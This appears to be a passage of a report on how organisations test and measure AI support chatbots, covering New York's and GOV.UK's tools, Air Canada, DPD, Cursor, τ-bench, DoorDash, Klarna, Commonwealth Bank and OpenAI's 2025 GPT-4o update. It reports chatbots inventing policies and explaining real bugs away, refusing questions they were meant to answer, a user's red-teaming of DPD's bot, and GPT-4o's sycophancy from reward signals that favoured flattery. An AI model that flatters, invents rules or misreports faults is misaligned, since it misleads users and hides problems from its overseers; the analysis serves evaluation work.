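Releasing the tool in stages limited how many people received wrong answers while GDS was still finding faults. At an error rate of 10%, the 2,670 questions in the app pilot would produce at most about 270 inaccurate answers. If a tenth of the app's registered users opted in and asked questions at the same rate, there could be 23,000 inaccurate answers every four weeks. But the staged release also took time, and people in Britain waited two and a half years longer than New Yorkers for a tool that most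 early users had found useful. GDS did not measure whether those people would have done better with ordinary search.

### What a disclaimer can repair

From early on, New York's chatbot had a small disclaimer that it might "occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content", on a page that also described it as trained to provide official business information. After The Markup's first story, the city labelled it "a beta product" and told users to check its answers and not to treat them as legal or professional advice. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* reports that the chatbot answered yes when asked whether it could be used for professional business advice. Later, users had to accept its limitations before they could ask anything.

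A warning of this kind can make people more careful, but it does not show which answers are wrong. A user who takes it seriously has to look everything up, and the city had offered the chatbot to save people that work. Links sometimes help. For example, an owner who opened the page on tip reporting might have noticed that it did not support the answer. But The Markup found that the chatbot often provided no links, and no link can confirm that a regulation does not exist.

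People may also discount the warning because they trust the organization giving the answer. GDS found in its first pilot that some users dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name. By 2026 it reported that users expected such warnings and appreciated being able to check answers at the source, but it did not report how many did check.

Narrowing the chatbot's scope had more effect than the disclaimer because it changed the answers. On 11 April 2024, two weeks after The Markup's story, Brick Underground's *We asked NYC's chatbot our real estate questions* reported that the chatbot no longer answered whether landlords must accept vouchers. It also declined to answer any of 13 questions from renters. It still answered a question about heating, but gave the overnight minimum as 55°F when the law requires 62°F. Refusals can also make a chatbot less useful. In 2025, after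 the city had widened the scope again to cover general services, the chatbot was refusing questions about trash collection and business licences, which it was supposed to answer.

Disclaimers also affect who bears the consequences of an error. Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small businesses, said in March 2024 that what had happened to Air Canada, which was sued over its chatbot's wrong answer about refunds, "can't happen to government". A notice that the answers are not legal advice may make it harder for a fined owner to blame the city. It doesn't protect the waiter whose tips the owner took or the tenant whose voucher the landlord refused, because neither of them saw it.

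## Air Canada, DPD and Cursor: support assistants that gave wrong or unfit answers

In February 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger for wrong advice its chatbot gave about refunds. The parcel firm DPD and Anysphere, which makes the code editor Cursor, have also had to publicly explain wrong or unfit answers from their support assistants. In all three cases a customer found the fault, and little is known about how the company had tested its assistant.

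### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), quotes the chatbot's reply that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. But the words "bereavement fares" in that reply linked to a page stating that passengers could not claim the fare after completing their trip.

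Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied for the refund on 17 November and exchanged emails with the airline over the winter. On 8 February 2023, 89 days after the chatbot conversation, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. Air Canada still refused the refund. The decision does not show whether the airline corrected the reply or how many other passengers had received it.

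The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but never explained why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" because it in effect made the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He rejected the defence because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and a company is responsible for everything on its website. University of Sydney (2026), in a comment on a newer case at the retailer Woolworths, attributes the "separate legal entity" argument to Air Canada, but the phrase is Rivers's interpretation of the airline's defence.

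Air Canada also pointed out that the correct rule was on another page. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of the website against another. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees. (Two slips in the tribunal's addition made the damages C$20 too low.)

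That reasoning is a problem for any organisation that relies on links to correct its chatbot's mistakes. But the decision mentions no warning like the one on New York's chatbot, and Air Canada did not submit the contract terms it wanted to rely on. The decision therefore doesn't settle whether a clear notice or a contract would have protected the airline. As a small-claims decision, it also does not bind other courts.

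The tribunal did not establish what technology Air Canada's chatbot used. Rivers noted that the airline had given no information about the nature of its chatbot, and he described chatbots only as automated systems that respond to a user's input. Commentators still often treat the case as one about AI, and one lawyer's commentary has "AI chatbot" in its title (Sookman, 2024). The conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when many company chatbots selected from replies written by staff. If Air Canada's did too, the wrong advice was a human mistake or an outdated policy, and everyone who triggered that reply received it.

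The case is therefore not evidence of how language models perform, but it does show that any support assistant must describe a refund rule as the company applies it. Staff can test this by turning each rule into a question and comparing the answer with the official page. A fixed reply needs only one check until somebody edits the reply or the policy, but staff have to ask a language model the same question repeatedly because its answers can vary.

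### DPD: a fault after an update

In January 2024, Ashley Beauchamp, a musician in London, was trying to find a missing parcel, but DPD's chatbot gave him no useful information, according to The Guardian's *DPD AI chatbot swears, calls itself ‘useless’ and criticises delivery firm* (2024). He began to experiment with it, asking for a joke and then a poem criticising the company. The chatbot produced both, and it also swore. HCAMag's *AI chatbot calls DPD 'worst delivery firm in the world'* reproduces some of the replies and Beauchamp's 18 January post about them on X.

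*Delivery firm's AI chatbot swears at customer and criticises company* (Gregory, 2024) reported on 20 January that DPD had disabled part of the chatbot, so the company reacted within about two days. In a statement quoted in Silicon UK's *DPD Disables AI Chatbot After It Swears At Customer*, DPD said that it had used an AI element in its chat successfully for several years and that an error had occurred "after a system update yesterday". It said it had disabled the AI element immediately and was updating it.

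DPD did not explain what the update had changed, which could have been the model, its instructions or a filter on its replies. OpenAI and Anthropic have published much fuller accounts of their own faulty updates. The OECD's *DPD AI Chatbot Disabled After Swearing and Criticism* (2024), an entry in a register of AI incidents, names the update as the cause, but the only public evidence for this is DPD's statement. Nobody has shown that the previous version would have refused Beauchamp's requests. A tester could have checked this in a few minutes by asking both versions to swear and insult the company.

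Beauchamp's experiment was in effect red-teaming, so it does not show how often the chatbot swore. The chatbot's earlier failure to help him find his parcel may have been far more common, but it received less attention, and DPD's statement did not address it. A test for bad language would not have detected that failure.

### Cursor: an invented rule

Cursor is an AI coding tool, and many of its users work on more than one computer. On Monday 14 April 2025, one of them noticed that logging in on one machine ended the session on another, according to technology24foryou's *Company apologizes after AI support agent invents policy that causes user uproar* (2025). The user emailed Cursor's support address, and a language model called Sam replied with a policy that did not exist, that Cursor was designed for "one device per subscription as a core security feature".

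The user did not suspect a bot and reported the exchange on Reddit. Other users took it as confirmation of a new policy, according to Fanatical Futurist (2025), and some threatened to cancel their subscriptions. eWeek reports that Michael Truell, one of the company's founders, then wrote on Reddit, "We have no such policy". The press had reported the correction by Thursday. Truell also apologised on Hacker News, attributed the logouts to a change meant to make sessions more secure, and said the company now labelled AI replies in its support email.

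The commercial damage to Cursor is uncertain. CX Network's *Chatbot hallucination at Anysphere sparks customer backlash and subscription cancellations* describes a wave of cancellations. The AI Incident Database's *Cursor AI support bot ("Sam")* reports them more cautiously, and neither gives a number.

Sam's answer also hid a real fault, because it told a user who had accurately reported a bug that the behaviour was intended. Support messages are one of the main ways a software company learns what it has broken, so an assistant that explains faults away can weaken monitoring of the whole product. This user complained in public, but one who accepted the answer or quietly cancelled would have given the engineers nothing to investigate.

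A label on AI replies does not make them correct, just as New York's disclaimer did not. Anysphere could also require its assistant to find a company document that supports any rule it states, and to pass the question to a person if it finds none. Sam's rule would have failed that check because no such document existed. A person or program also has to compare the reply with the document, since Air Canada's chatbot linked to one that contradicted its answer.

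### τ-bench and pass^k

An assistant that usually states a rule correctly may still give two customers different answers. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service assistants, introduced a benchmark and a measure for such inconsistency.

In each task, a language model plays a customer, following instructions that the assistant cannot see. The assistant has a written policy and a set of functions for looking up and changing records in a database. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. If only one of these is possible, the customer wants whichever saves more money. To pass, the assistant must process the return of the bottle for $54.04 and tell the customer how much each option would save. A program compares the final database with the correct one and searches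 the replies for the two amounts. This check is quick and objective, but an assistant can still pass if it processes the return without first asking the customer for the confirmation that the policy requires.

The measure, pass^k, is the chance that an assistant succeeds on all *k* tries at the same task, averaged over tasks. If testers run a task *n* times and *c* of those tries succeed, they estimate it as

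C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* tries out of *n*. The formula gives the share of all possible groups of *k* tries that contain only successes. With nine successes in ten tries, pass^2 is 36/45, or 80%.

If each try succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, then

pass^8 = 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43.

An assistant that succeeds 90% of the time would therefore succeed on eight tries in a row less than half the time. Programmers more often use pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds, which here would be almost exactly 100%. That suits code, because a program can test ten attempts and keep the one that works, but a customer asking for a refund normally gets one attempt.

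### Why repeated tries are not independent

Two assistants that both average 90% on a benchmark can differ in how consistently they succeed at each task. Suppose one always succeeds at nine of ten tasks and always fails the tenth. Its pass^8, the average chance of succeeding at a task in all of eight tries, is also 90%. If the other succeeds 90% of the time at every task, its pass^8 is 43%.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) analyses the general case in which repeated tries share some condition, such as the prompt template, the state of a cache or the difficulty of the task. If *p* is the chance of success under a given condition, pass^k is the average of *p*ᵏ over the conditions, which is always at least the *k*th power of the average *p*. Shared conditions therefore tend to make pass^k higher, and pass@k lower, than a calculation that assumes independent tries would suggest. *Beyond pass@1*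 (2026) tested the assumption of independence and found that it failed systematically.

The effect is large in published results. In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded at 61% of the retail tasks on one try and just under 25% on all eight. If each try had independently had a 61% chance of success, it would have passed all eight on about 2% of tasks. In Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge*, a May 2026 update on a newer set of banking tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 37.4% on one try and 20.6% on all four. Independent tries would again have given about 2%. When one try succeeded, the other three also did about 55% of the time (20.6 / 37.4).

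This clustering helps a company. If an assistant nearly always fails at certain kinds of request, staff can identify them in testing and send them to a person. That would be much harder if failures were spread evenly over every kind of request.

Dependence between responses makes it harder for a company to rule out failures. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) warns that live requests can share users, caches or retrieved documents, so 2,000 responses can contain much less information than 2,000 independent trials. Suppose testers ask 50 questions about each of 40 policy pages, and the assistant gets either all or none of the questions about a page right. If all 2,000 answers are correct, the rule of three seems to give an upper limit of 0.15% on the failure rate. But the testers have tried only 40 independent cases, so the limit is about 7.5%.

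Repeating an identical task also doesn't test whether an assistant can handle the differences between customers' cases. Two passengers who want a refund rarely have the same ticket, dates and reason. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) tested whether assistants could handle ten different cases of the same type of office task. One kind of assistant, tested with four language models, succeeded at least once on between 33% and 55% of the task types, but did not handle all ten cases of any type. A company that tested one case of each type could easily have concluded that the assistant could do many of these tasks.

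### Scores on the newer versions

Several groups have extended τ-bench since 2024. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako et al., 2026) translated three sets of tasks into Japanese, replaced American names, addresses and prices with Japanese ones, and tested 18 models. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek et al., 2026) added the banking tasks, for which an assistant has to search 698 documents. The most recent banking scores are on the *𝜏³-Banking Benchmark* page of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester.

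| Tasks | Best score on one try | Model | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, in Japanese | 90.7% | Claude Fable 5 | Yano and colleagues, October 2026 |
| Retail, in Japanese | 85.1% | Qwen3.5-397B | Yano and colleagues, October 2026 |
| Telecom, in Japanese | 99.4% | Claude Fable 5 | Yano and colleagues, October 2026 |
| Banking | 25.5% | GPT-5.2 | Shi and colleagues, March 2026 |
| Banking | 37.4% | GPT-5.5 | Sierra, May 2026 |
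| Banking | 51.3% | Qwen3.8 Max | Artificial Analysis, December 2026 |

The best banking score doubled in nine months, although the three testers did not use identical set-ups. That score may also understate what current models can do, because Artificial Analysis replaced these tasks in its main index in September and may not have run all the newest models on them. The best models now score close to the maximum on the telecom tasks, so those tasks can no longer distinguish between them.

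Banking is harder partly because a request requires about 19 documents on average. Search is only part of the difficulty, since the best score was still only 39.7% when Shi and colleagues gave the models exactly the documents they needed. In one task, the customer wants to dispute a charge and raise a credit limit, but the bank automatically rejects a higher limit while a dispute is open. Many assistants carried out the requests in the order the customer made them. In another task, the customer falsely claims that the bank has approved all the disputes, and many assistants paid out the credits without checking.

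In Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, published in March 2026, voice assistants completed 26–38% of tasks with realistic noise and interruptions, while text assistants that reason before replying completed about 85%. When a voice assistant misheard a name or email address, it could not verify the caller, and the rest of the task failed.

The benchmarks also contain mistakes. Yano and colleagues found that about 10% of the original airline and retail tasks were invalid, for example because the customer's instructions didn't say which of several payment cards to use. They also found that the scoring software treated empty replies as technical faults, retried up to three times, and left the conversation out of the score if the fault persisted. One small model, Qwen3.5-4B, scored 93.3% on the English airline tasks this way, but only 28.7% when its empty replies were counted as failures. The correction made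 little difference to the strongest models, which rarely return empty replies. New York's office raised its chatbot's accuracy figure with a similar scoring method.

The customers are also simulated. Shi and colleagues had people check 194 conversations, and the simulated customer had made an error serious enough to spoil the task in only four. This shows that the simulator follows its instructions, but not that it behaves like a real customer. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) concludes from tests on τ-bench that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for people. A good score is therefore a reason to try an assistant with real customers, but it does not reliably predict how often the assistant will fail them.

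### DoorDash's tests and live checks

DoorDash, a US delivery company, has published a more detailed account of its testing than Air Canada, DPD or Cursor has. *Path to high-quality LLM-based Dasher support automation* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant for the independent contractors who make DoorDash's deliveries. The assistant summarises the worker's problem, looks for similar past cases and answers from the help articles that resolved them. Early versions sometimes gave answers that sounded right but relied on outdated or incorrect information about DoorDash from the model's training data.

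Before release, any change to the instructions for DoorDash's assistant triggers a set of tests, and a failed test blocks the change. Staff add newly discovered problems to the set. In live use, software first measures how closely each reply matches passages in the help articles. If the match is poor, a second language model checks whether the articles support the reply and whether it fits the conversation and complies with company policy. A reply that fails does not reach the worker, and the system can try again or hand over to a person. DoorDash had tried a more sophisticated check, but it was too slow and expensive to run on every reply.

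This arrangement would probably have stopped an answer like Sam's, because no article would have resembled it. An answer like Air Canada's might still have passed, because a sentence that allows refunds after travel uses nearly the same words as one that forbids them. The first check could rate the match as good, and then the second would not run.

Jia and colleagues report that the live checks reduced hallucinations by 90% and potentially severe compliance problems by 99%. These are DoorDash's own figures, and the account doesn't include the original rates or the method of counting. The assistant was helping thousands of workers a day. If it had 5,000 conversations a day and 10% originally contained a hallucination, a 90% reduction would leave 50 such conversations a day, or five if the original rate was 1%. DoorDash also has people review a random sample of transcripts, which could provide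 the missing rate.

The later account *A simulation and evaluation flywheel to develop LLM chatbots at scale* (Warne, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tests its support chatbots with simulated customers modelled on past conversations. Language-model graders each check one narrow point about a conversation, such as whether the chatbot followed the policy. Staff adjust each grader's instructions until its verdicts match human labels closely enough. A chatbot change that passes these tests then goes through an A/B test, and the same graders monitor it in live use.

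The team used this method to fix hallucinations that it attributed to too much raw data in the chatbot's input. After the team replaced the raw data with a structured summary of the case, hallucinations in simulation fell by 90%. Warne and colleagues report that the result carried over to live use, but give no live figure. The test scenarios came from conversations in which the chatbot had already failed, and the team tried dozens of versions on them, so some of the improvement may be specific to those scenarios. The live check used the same graders, so it also has the same weakness as Stanford's.

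Simulation makes large tests practical. DoorDash can run more than 200 conversations in under five minutes. For some serious problems, Warne and colleagues suggest requiring a pass rate of 99.9%. By the rule of three, showing that rate takes about 3,000 conversations without a failure, or under 75 minutes at DoorDash's speed. But the rule assumes that the conversations are independent, and 3,000 simulations built from a limited set of scenarios are less independent than conversations with 3,000 different customers.

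## Klarna and Commonwealth Bank: judging an assistant by the calls it handles

A company that receives millions of enquiries cannot read every reply as People's Law School did, so it usually judges its support assistant by totals and averages. In 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its chatbot was doing the work of 700 people. In 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia decided that a voice bot had made 45 jobs unnecessary, but it reversed the decision within weeks. Klarna kept its chatbot, although the press often reports that the company abandoned it.

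### What the usual measures count

Customer service departments mostly rely on five measures. The containment rate is the share of contacts that end without involving staff. The resolution rate is the share that solve the customer's problem. Handling time is how long a contact lasts. The repeat-contact rate is the share of contacts after which the customer comes back about the same problem within a set period, such as three days. Satisfaction is usually the average score from customers who answer a survey afterwards.

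Software can record when a chat ended, but not whether a customer's refund arrived. Companies therefore often assume a problem was solved if the customer did not ask for a person or come back, which counts customers who gave up as successes. CX Today, a trade publication, warns that rewarding containment (ending chats without a transfer to a person) above all else can leave customers with a problem that was "technically answered but not genuinely resolved".

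In an invented example, 1,000 customers contact a shop each week. The shop then makes the button for reaching a person harder to find. Chats with the bot take 2 minutes and chats with staff take 11.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ended without staff | 500 (50%) | 700 (70%) |
| Solved by the bot | 400 | 460 |
| Solved by staff | 450 | 270 |
| All problems solved | 850 | 730 |
| Average handling time | 6.5 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

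Containment and handling time both improve, but 120 fewer customers have their problem solved. Satisfaction scores may not fall, because people who close the window in frustration often skip the survey. The repeat contact rate could rise or fall. If half of the customers with unsolved problems try again, it rises from 7.5% to 13.5%, which should alert the shop. But if the change leaves most of them thinking that another attempt is pointless, and only a fifth try again, it falls to 5.4%.

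### Klarna's first month

Klarna launched its assistant, built on OpenAI's technology, in early 2024 and published results after a month. FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats* reproduces the announcement. The assistant was available around the clock in 23 markets and more than 35 languages, which is a real benefit to customers who have questions at night. The other claims mix counts with conclusions Klarna drew from them.

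| Klarna's claim | What it could count | What it had to infer |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of all chats | Chats the assistant took | That customers got what they needed |
| 25% drop in repeat inquiries | Customers who asked again | That the assistant was more accurate |
| Under 2 minutes, compared with 11 before | Length of chats | That the problem was solved by the end |
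| Satisfaction on par with human agents | Scores from those who gave one | That the others felt the same |
| Work of 700 full-time agents | Number of conversations | How many an agent would have handled |

Klarna also projected a financial improvement of $40 million, according to Fortune (2024), but after one month this could only be a forecast.

Of these figures, the drop in repeat inquiries comes closest to showing whether problems were solved. It could still be misleading if Klarna compared the assistant's chats with those of its staff, since the assistant probably received easier questions. Suppose 10% of customers with easy questions come back, and 30% of those with hard ones, regardless of who answers. If staff receive equal numbers of each, their repeat rate is 20%. If three-quarters of the assistant's questions are easy, its rate is 15%, which is 25% lower even though the assistant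 is no better at answering either kind.

Much of the 11 minutes was probably time the customer spent waiting, since agents normally handle several chats at once. If agents had worked on each chat for the full 11 minutes, 2.3 million chats would have kept about 2,600 people busy for a month of 160 working hours, not 700. The assistant does save customers that wait, but it reduces staff work by less than the difference between the two times suggests.

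The number of jobs depends even more on how Klarna calculates it. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said in *Klarna CEO* (Kantrowitz, 2025) that the assistant was handling 1.3 million "errands" a month, the equivalent of about 800 people. That is about 1,600 errands per person, whereas the first month's figures imply 3,300 conversations per person, a rate at which 1.3 million would equal only about 400 jobs. The assistant had taken on harder questions by then, such as why Klarna had refused someone a service, and one errand may involve several conversations. Either could explain the difference, but the figures of 700 and 800 jobs are not directly comparable.

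Klarna also gave Kantrowitz the same figures for repeat inquiries, chat length and share of chats as it had published 15 months earlier. All three are unlikely to have stayed the same while the assistant took on harder work, so some may have been the old results.

### Klarna did not abandon the assistant

Reports that Klarna had changed its mind began with an interview Siemiatkowski gave Bloomberg in May 2025. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* quotes him as saying that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality". He promised that customers would always be able to reach a person. Ivanova's *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (2025) described this as a reversal. In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* still listed Klarna among companies whose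 AI had not delivered the expected results.

Klarna changed its plans for human support but kept using the assistant. A week after the Bloomberg interview, Siemiatkowski told Kantrowitz that the assistant was getting more work and still took two-thirds of chats. The new recruits were to handle complex conversations that Klarna had outsourced. According to PYMNTS, he hoped they would eventually replace the few thousand outsourced agents whom Klarna still used. The recruits were therefore mainly replacing other people rather than the assistant, which had never replaced all of Klarna's agents.

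In November 2025, Klarna (2025) told investors that the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time jobs and had saved $60 million. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Klarna Recruits Its Own Customers as Service Reps* that in early 2026 Siemiatkowski was recruiting the company's customers to answer questions part-time. According to CX Dive, he described human help as a "VIP experience", while the assistant answered easy questions. He still planned to reduce headcount and outsourcing in the long term.

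His remark about lower quality is harder to interpret, because he gave no figures and could have meant the assistant, the outsourced agents or how Klarna divided work between them. It does suggest a problem that the published averages had not shown. The assistant's average satisfaction score matched that of human agents, but an average made up mostly of easy questions can stay high while customers with a disputed payment get poor service.

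### Klarna's savings

Klarna's accounts provide a rough check on the savings, though they combine customer service with other operations. According to figures that Fintech Takes (2025) took from the company's filing for its stock market listing, spending on customer service and operations fell 16%, from $287 million in 2022 to $240 million in 2023, before the assistant existed. It fell another 15%, to $203 million, in 2024, the year the assistant launched. Costs were therefore falling about as fast before the assistant as after it.

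The assistant may still have saved money. Klarna may have already made the easiest cuts in 2023, in which case costs might have levelled off without the assistant. The $60 million is also an estimate of what human agents would have cost, so it would not appear in any accounts. It works out at about $70,000 per job, and its accuracy depends on what Klarna would have paid agents, many of them outsourced.

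More recently, the spending has risen by 14%, from $51 million in the second quarter of 2025 to $58 million in the second quarter of 2026 (Klarna, 2026). Over the same period, the value of purchases through Klarna grew by 18% and the number of active consumers by 8%. Spending therefore fell by about 4% per dollar of purchases but rose by about 5% per active consumer, and neither figure isolates the assistant's effect.

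Anyone following later results should also check which product they refer to, because in November 2026 Klarna opened a waiting list for a personal shopping assistant that it also calls its "AI-assistant" (Klarna, *From returns to restaurant bookings*, 2026).

### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 roles, including 45 that it planned to replace with a voice bot on its enquiries line, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bank reasoned that automating simple queries would free staff for complex ones, Cyber Daily reports.

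The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*. The Market Online describes the 2,000 as a reduction the bank had expected, which would not be evidence that the bot was working.

Employees told their union that calls were in fact increasing. The Finance Sector Union's announcement to members, *WIN*, reports that the bank was offering overtime and directing team leaders to answer the phones. The union says it took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, because the bank repeatedly refused to be open about call volumes. In August the bank reversed the 45 job cuts.

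Commonwealth Bank confirmed to Information Age that its decision to cut 45 jobs had been incorrect. It apologised and called its original assessment of staffing needs incomplete, according to People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles*. It also began reviewing its internal processes. Affected employees could keep their jobs, move elsewhere in the bank or leave, the bank said in The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*.

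The union had an interest in showing that the bot did not work, and much of its evidence came from members' accounts. But the bank could have used its own records to disprove the union's specific claims about overtime and team leaders answering phones, and it conceded instead.

The bot may have reduced the staff's workload even though calls rose. If demand grew by 3,000 calls a week for other reasons and the bot handled 2,000, staff would still receive 1,000 more than before. Measuring the bot's effect would require a comparison group, such as callers randomly sent straight to a person. For staffing, though, the bank only needed to know how much work was still reaching its employees.

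Even if calls had fallen by 2,000 a week, as the bank claimed, that would hardly have justified cutting 45 jobs. It is only about nine calls a day for each job. Forty-five people working 38 hours a week supply 1,710 hours, and to fill those hours each call would have had to take about 51 minutes of staff time. Simple queries usually take a few minutes. At ten minutes each, including notes, 2,000 calls take about 333 hours, or the work of nine full-time staff. The bank may have had other reasons for choosing 45.

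The calls left for staff are also longer on average, because the bot takes the simple ones. Suppose a call centre receives 5,000 simple calls of 4 minutes each and 5,000 complex ones of 12 minutes each. If a bot takes 2,000 simple calls, staff receive 20% fewer calls but have only 10% less work.

### Experiments with a comparison group

Randomised trials can separate an assistant's effect from changes in demand or in the kinds of question it receives. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports one from Taobao, the main shopping site of the Chinese company Alibaba. The assistant there supported human agents rather than replacing them. It read an agent's chat with a customer and suggested a diagnosis of the problem and a solution, which the agent could send, edit or ignore.

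For four weeks in January and February 2024, Alibaba gave the assistant to 2,895 randomly chosen agents and withheld it from 3,045 others. All had been in the job for less than a year. The researchers used data on about 2.56 million chats to compare how each group's results changed from the previous four weeks. They counted a problem as resolved if the customer did not come back about it within three days.

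| Measure | Level | Effect of access to the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | 36 seconds | 7.9% shorter |
| Length of chat | 466 seconds | 1.1% shorter |
| Customer rating, out of 5 | 3.46 | 0.042 higher |
| Ratings of 1 or 2 | 35% | 1.2 points lower |
| Repeat contact within three days | 38% | No significant change |

These effects are small partly because agents used the suggestions in only about a fifth of chats. For agents who used the assistant because they had been given access, Ni and colleagues estimate effects about four times as large, including a rise of 0.184 in the rating. But even then, customers were just as likely to contact the company again. A company that looked only at speed and ratings would have concluded that the assistant was solving more problems.

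One possible explanation is that solving many of these problems does not depend on the conversation. Agents sometimes have to contact a seller or get approval for a solution, and a better-written message will not make a late parcel arrive. People also care how a company treats them, so ratings are still worth having, but they do not measure whether the problem was solved, just as the quality of a clinical note does not measure whether the patient recovered.

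The average also hid harm to the fifth of agents with the highest ratings before the trial. In this group, agents with the assistant received lower ratings and had more customers return within three days. They spent longer away from each chat while answering others, and more of their customers made contact again within ten minutes. Ni and colleagues think the tool disrupted a way of working that had served these agents well.

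The researchers contrast their results with those of Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025), who studied technical support for businesses. The assistant in that study helped agents resolve more problems per hour, with the largest gains among less skilled staff, but satisfaction and the share of problems resolved changed little on average. In both settings, the tool sped up the work but did not clearly make customers' problems more likely to be solved.

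The comparison group determines what such a trial can show. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) describes an experiment in which 44,614 online shoppers asked a question before buying. About two-thirds got a chatbot, and the rest got an automatic message that customer service was unavailable. This comparison can show whether a chatbot is better than no service, which is useful for a small seller that cannot afford staff. But Klarna claimed that its assistant matched human agents, and testing that would require randomly assigning customers with the same kinds of question to the assistant or a human agent.

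### Measures that would have given earlier warning

Klarna could easily have run such a test. Detecting a fall in repeat contact from 20% to 19% takes about 25,000 chats in each group, which is about 1% of the chats the assistant handled in its first month. Klarna would have had to count customers who came back by phone or email as well as by chat. It could also have asked a random sample of customers, including those who left halfway through, a few days later whether their problem was solved. Separate results for simple questions, disputes and complaints would have been most likely to reveal the lower quality that Siemiatkowski later described.

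Klarna said on its investor call that by late 2025 it was examining 5,000 customer interactions in detail every week, though these may not have been conversations with the assistant. If 1,000 of them each week were randomly chosen assistant chats, reviewers would probably notice within a week or two if the share of chats with unsolved problems rose from 5% to 8%.

Commonwealth Bank could have used simpler measures. The best warning would have been the total hours its staff spent on calls each week, alongside waiting times and overtime. These figures reflect both the calls that the bot failed to handle and any growth in demand. The bank was already paying for the overtime, so it could have seen from its payroll records that the work remained before it told 45 people that their jobs were gone.

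## ChatGPT and Claude: faults in updates that passed the companies' tests

In April 2025 OpenAI released a worse version of ChatGPT despite having a randomised comparison of the kind that Klarna and Commonwealth Bank lacked. The update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, made the chatbot so eager to agree with people that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Anthropic has since published two accounts of faults in Claude that its own tests missed. Clinics, courts and shops build products on these companies' models, so a fault in a model can reach a product's users even if the clinic, court or shop has changed nothing.

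### How OpenAI tested the GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, software scores them, and training makes the kinds of reply that score well more likely. Each source of scores is called a reward signal. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

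Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, that OpenAI's engineers produced many candidate versions of a ChatGPT update and kept the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. The version OpenAI eventually released went through four kinds of check.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
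| Offline evaluations | Fixed test sets for mathematics, coding, chat, personality and usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide | Among the best candidates |
| Expert testing | Staff's impressions after long conversations with the model | Some felt it was slightly off |
| A/B test | A small group of users' ratings, preferences and usage | Users liked it |

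None of the release tests measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged it, and some of its researchers were studying related problems. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic built a test for sycophancy in 2022.

Accounts differ on how clear the experts' warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the new version too eager to validate users and opened a discussion channel about sycophancy. On either account, OpenAI relied on a favourable number from users over a vague warning from experts.

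### Why the A/B test favoured flattery

Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot about their business plans, and 100 of the plans are bad. The old version criticises the bad plans, while the new one praises every plan. If 80% of people like an answer that praises their plan and 40% like one that criticises it, the old version's approval rate is

(900 × 0.8 + 100 × 0.4) / 1,000 = 76%.

The new version scores 80%, so it wins the A/B test even though it misleads everyone who has a bad plan. Testing more people would only make the result more certain. Someone with a bad plan may take months to find out that the praise was wrong, long after the test has ended.

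The A/B test was also a poor check on the training because OpenAI had relied partly on thumbs-up ratings for both. If the training taught the model to exploit a weakness in those ratings, the result would look like an improvement in the test. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* similarly describes sycophancy as exploiting raters' quirks to make replies look better without improving them. The other measure in the A/B test, how often people came back each day, can also reward flattery.

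A direct test for sycophancy could give the model the same bad plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a rival's. A model that praises the plan only when it is the user's is sycophantic, regardless of how the user would have rated the answer.

### From release to rollback
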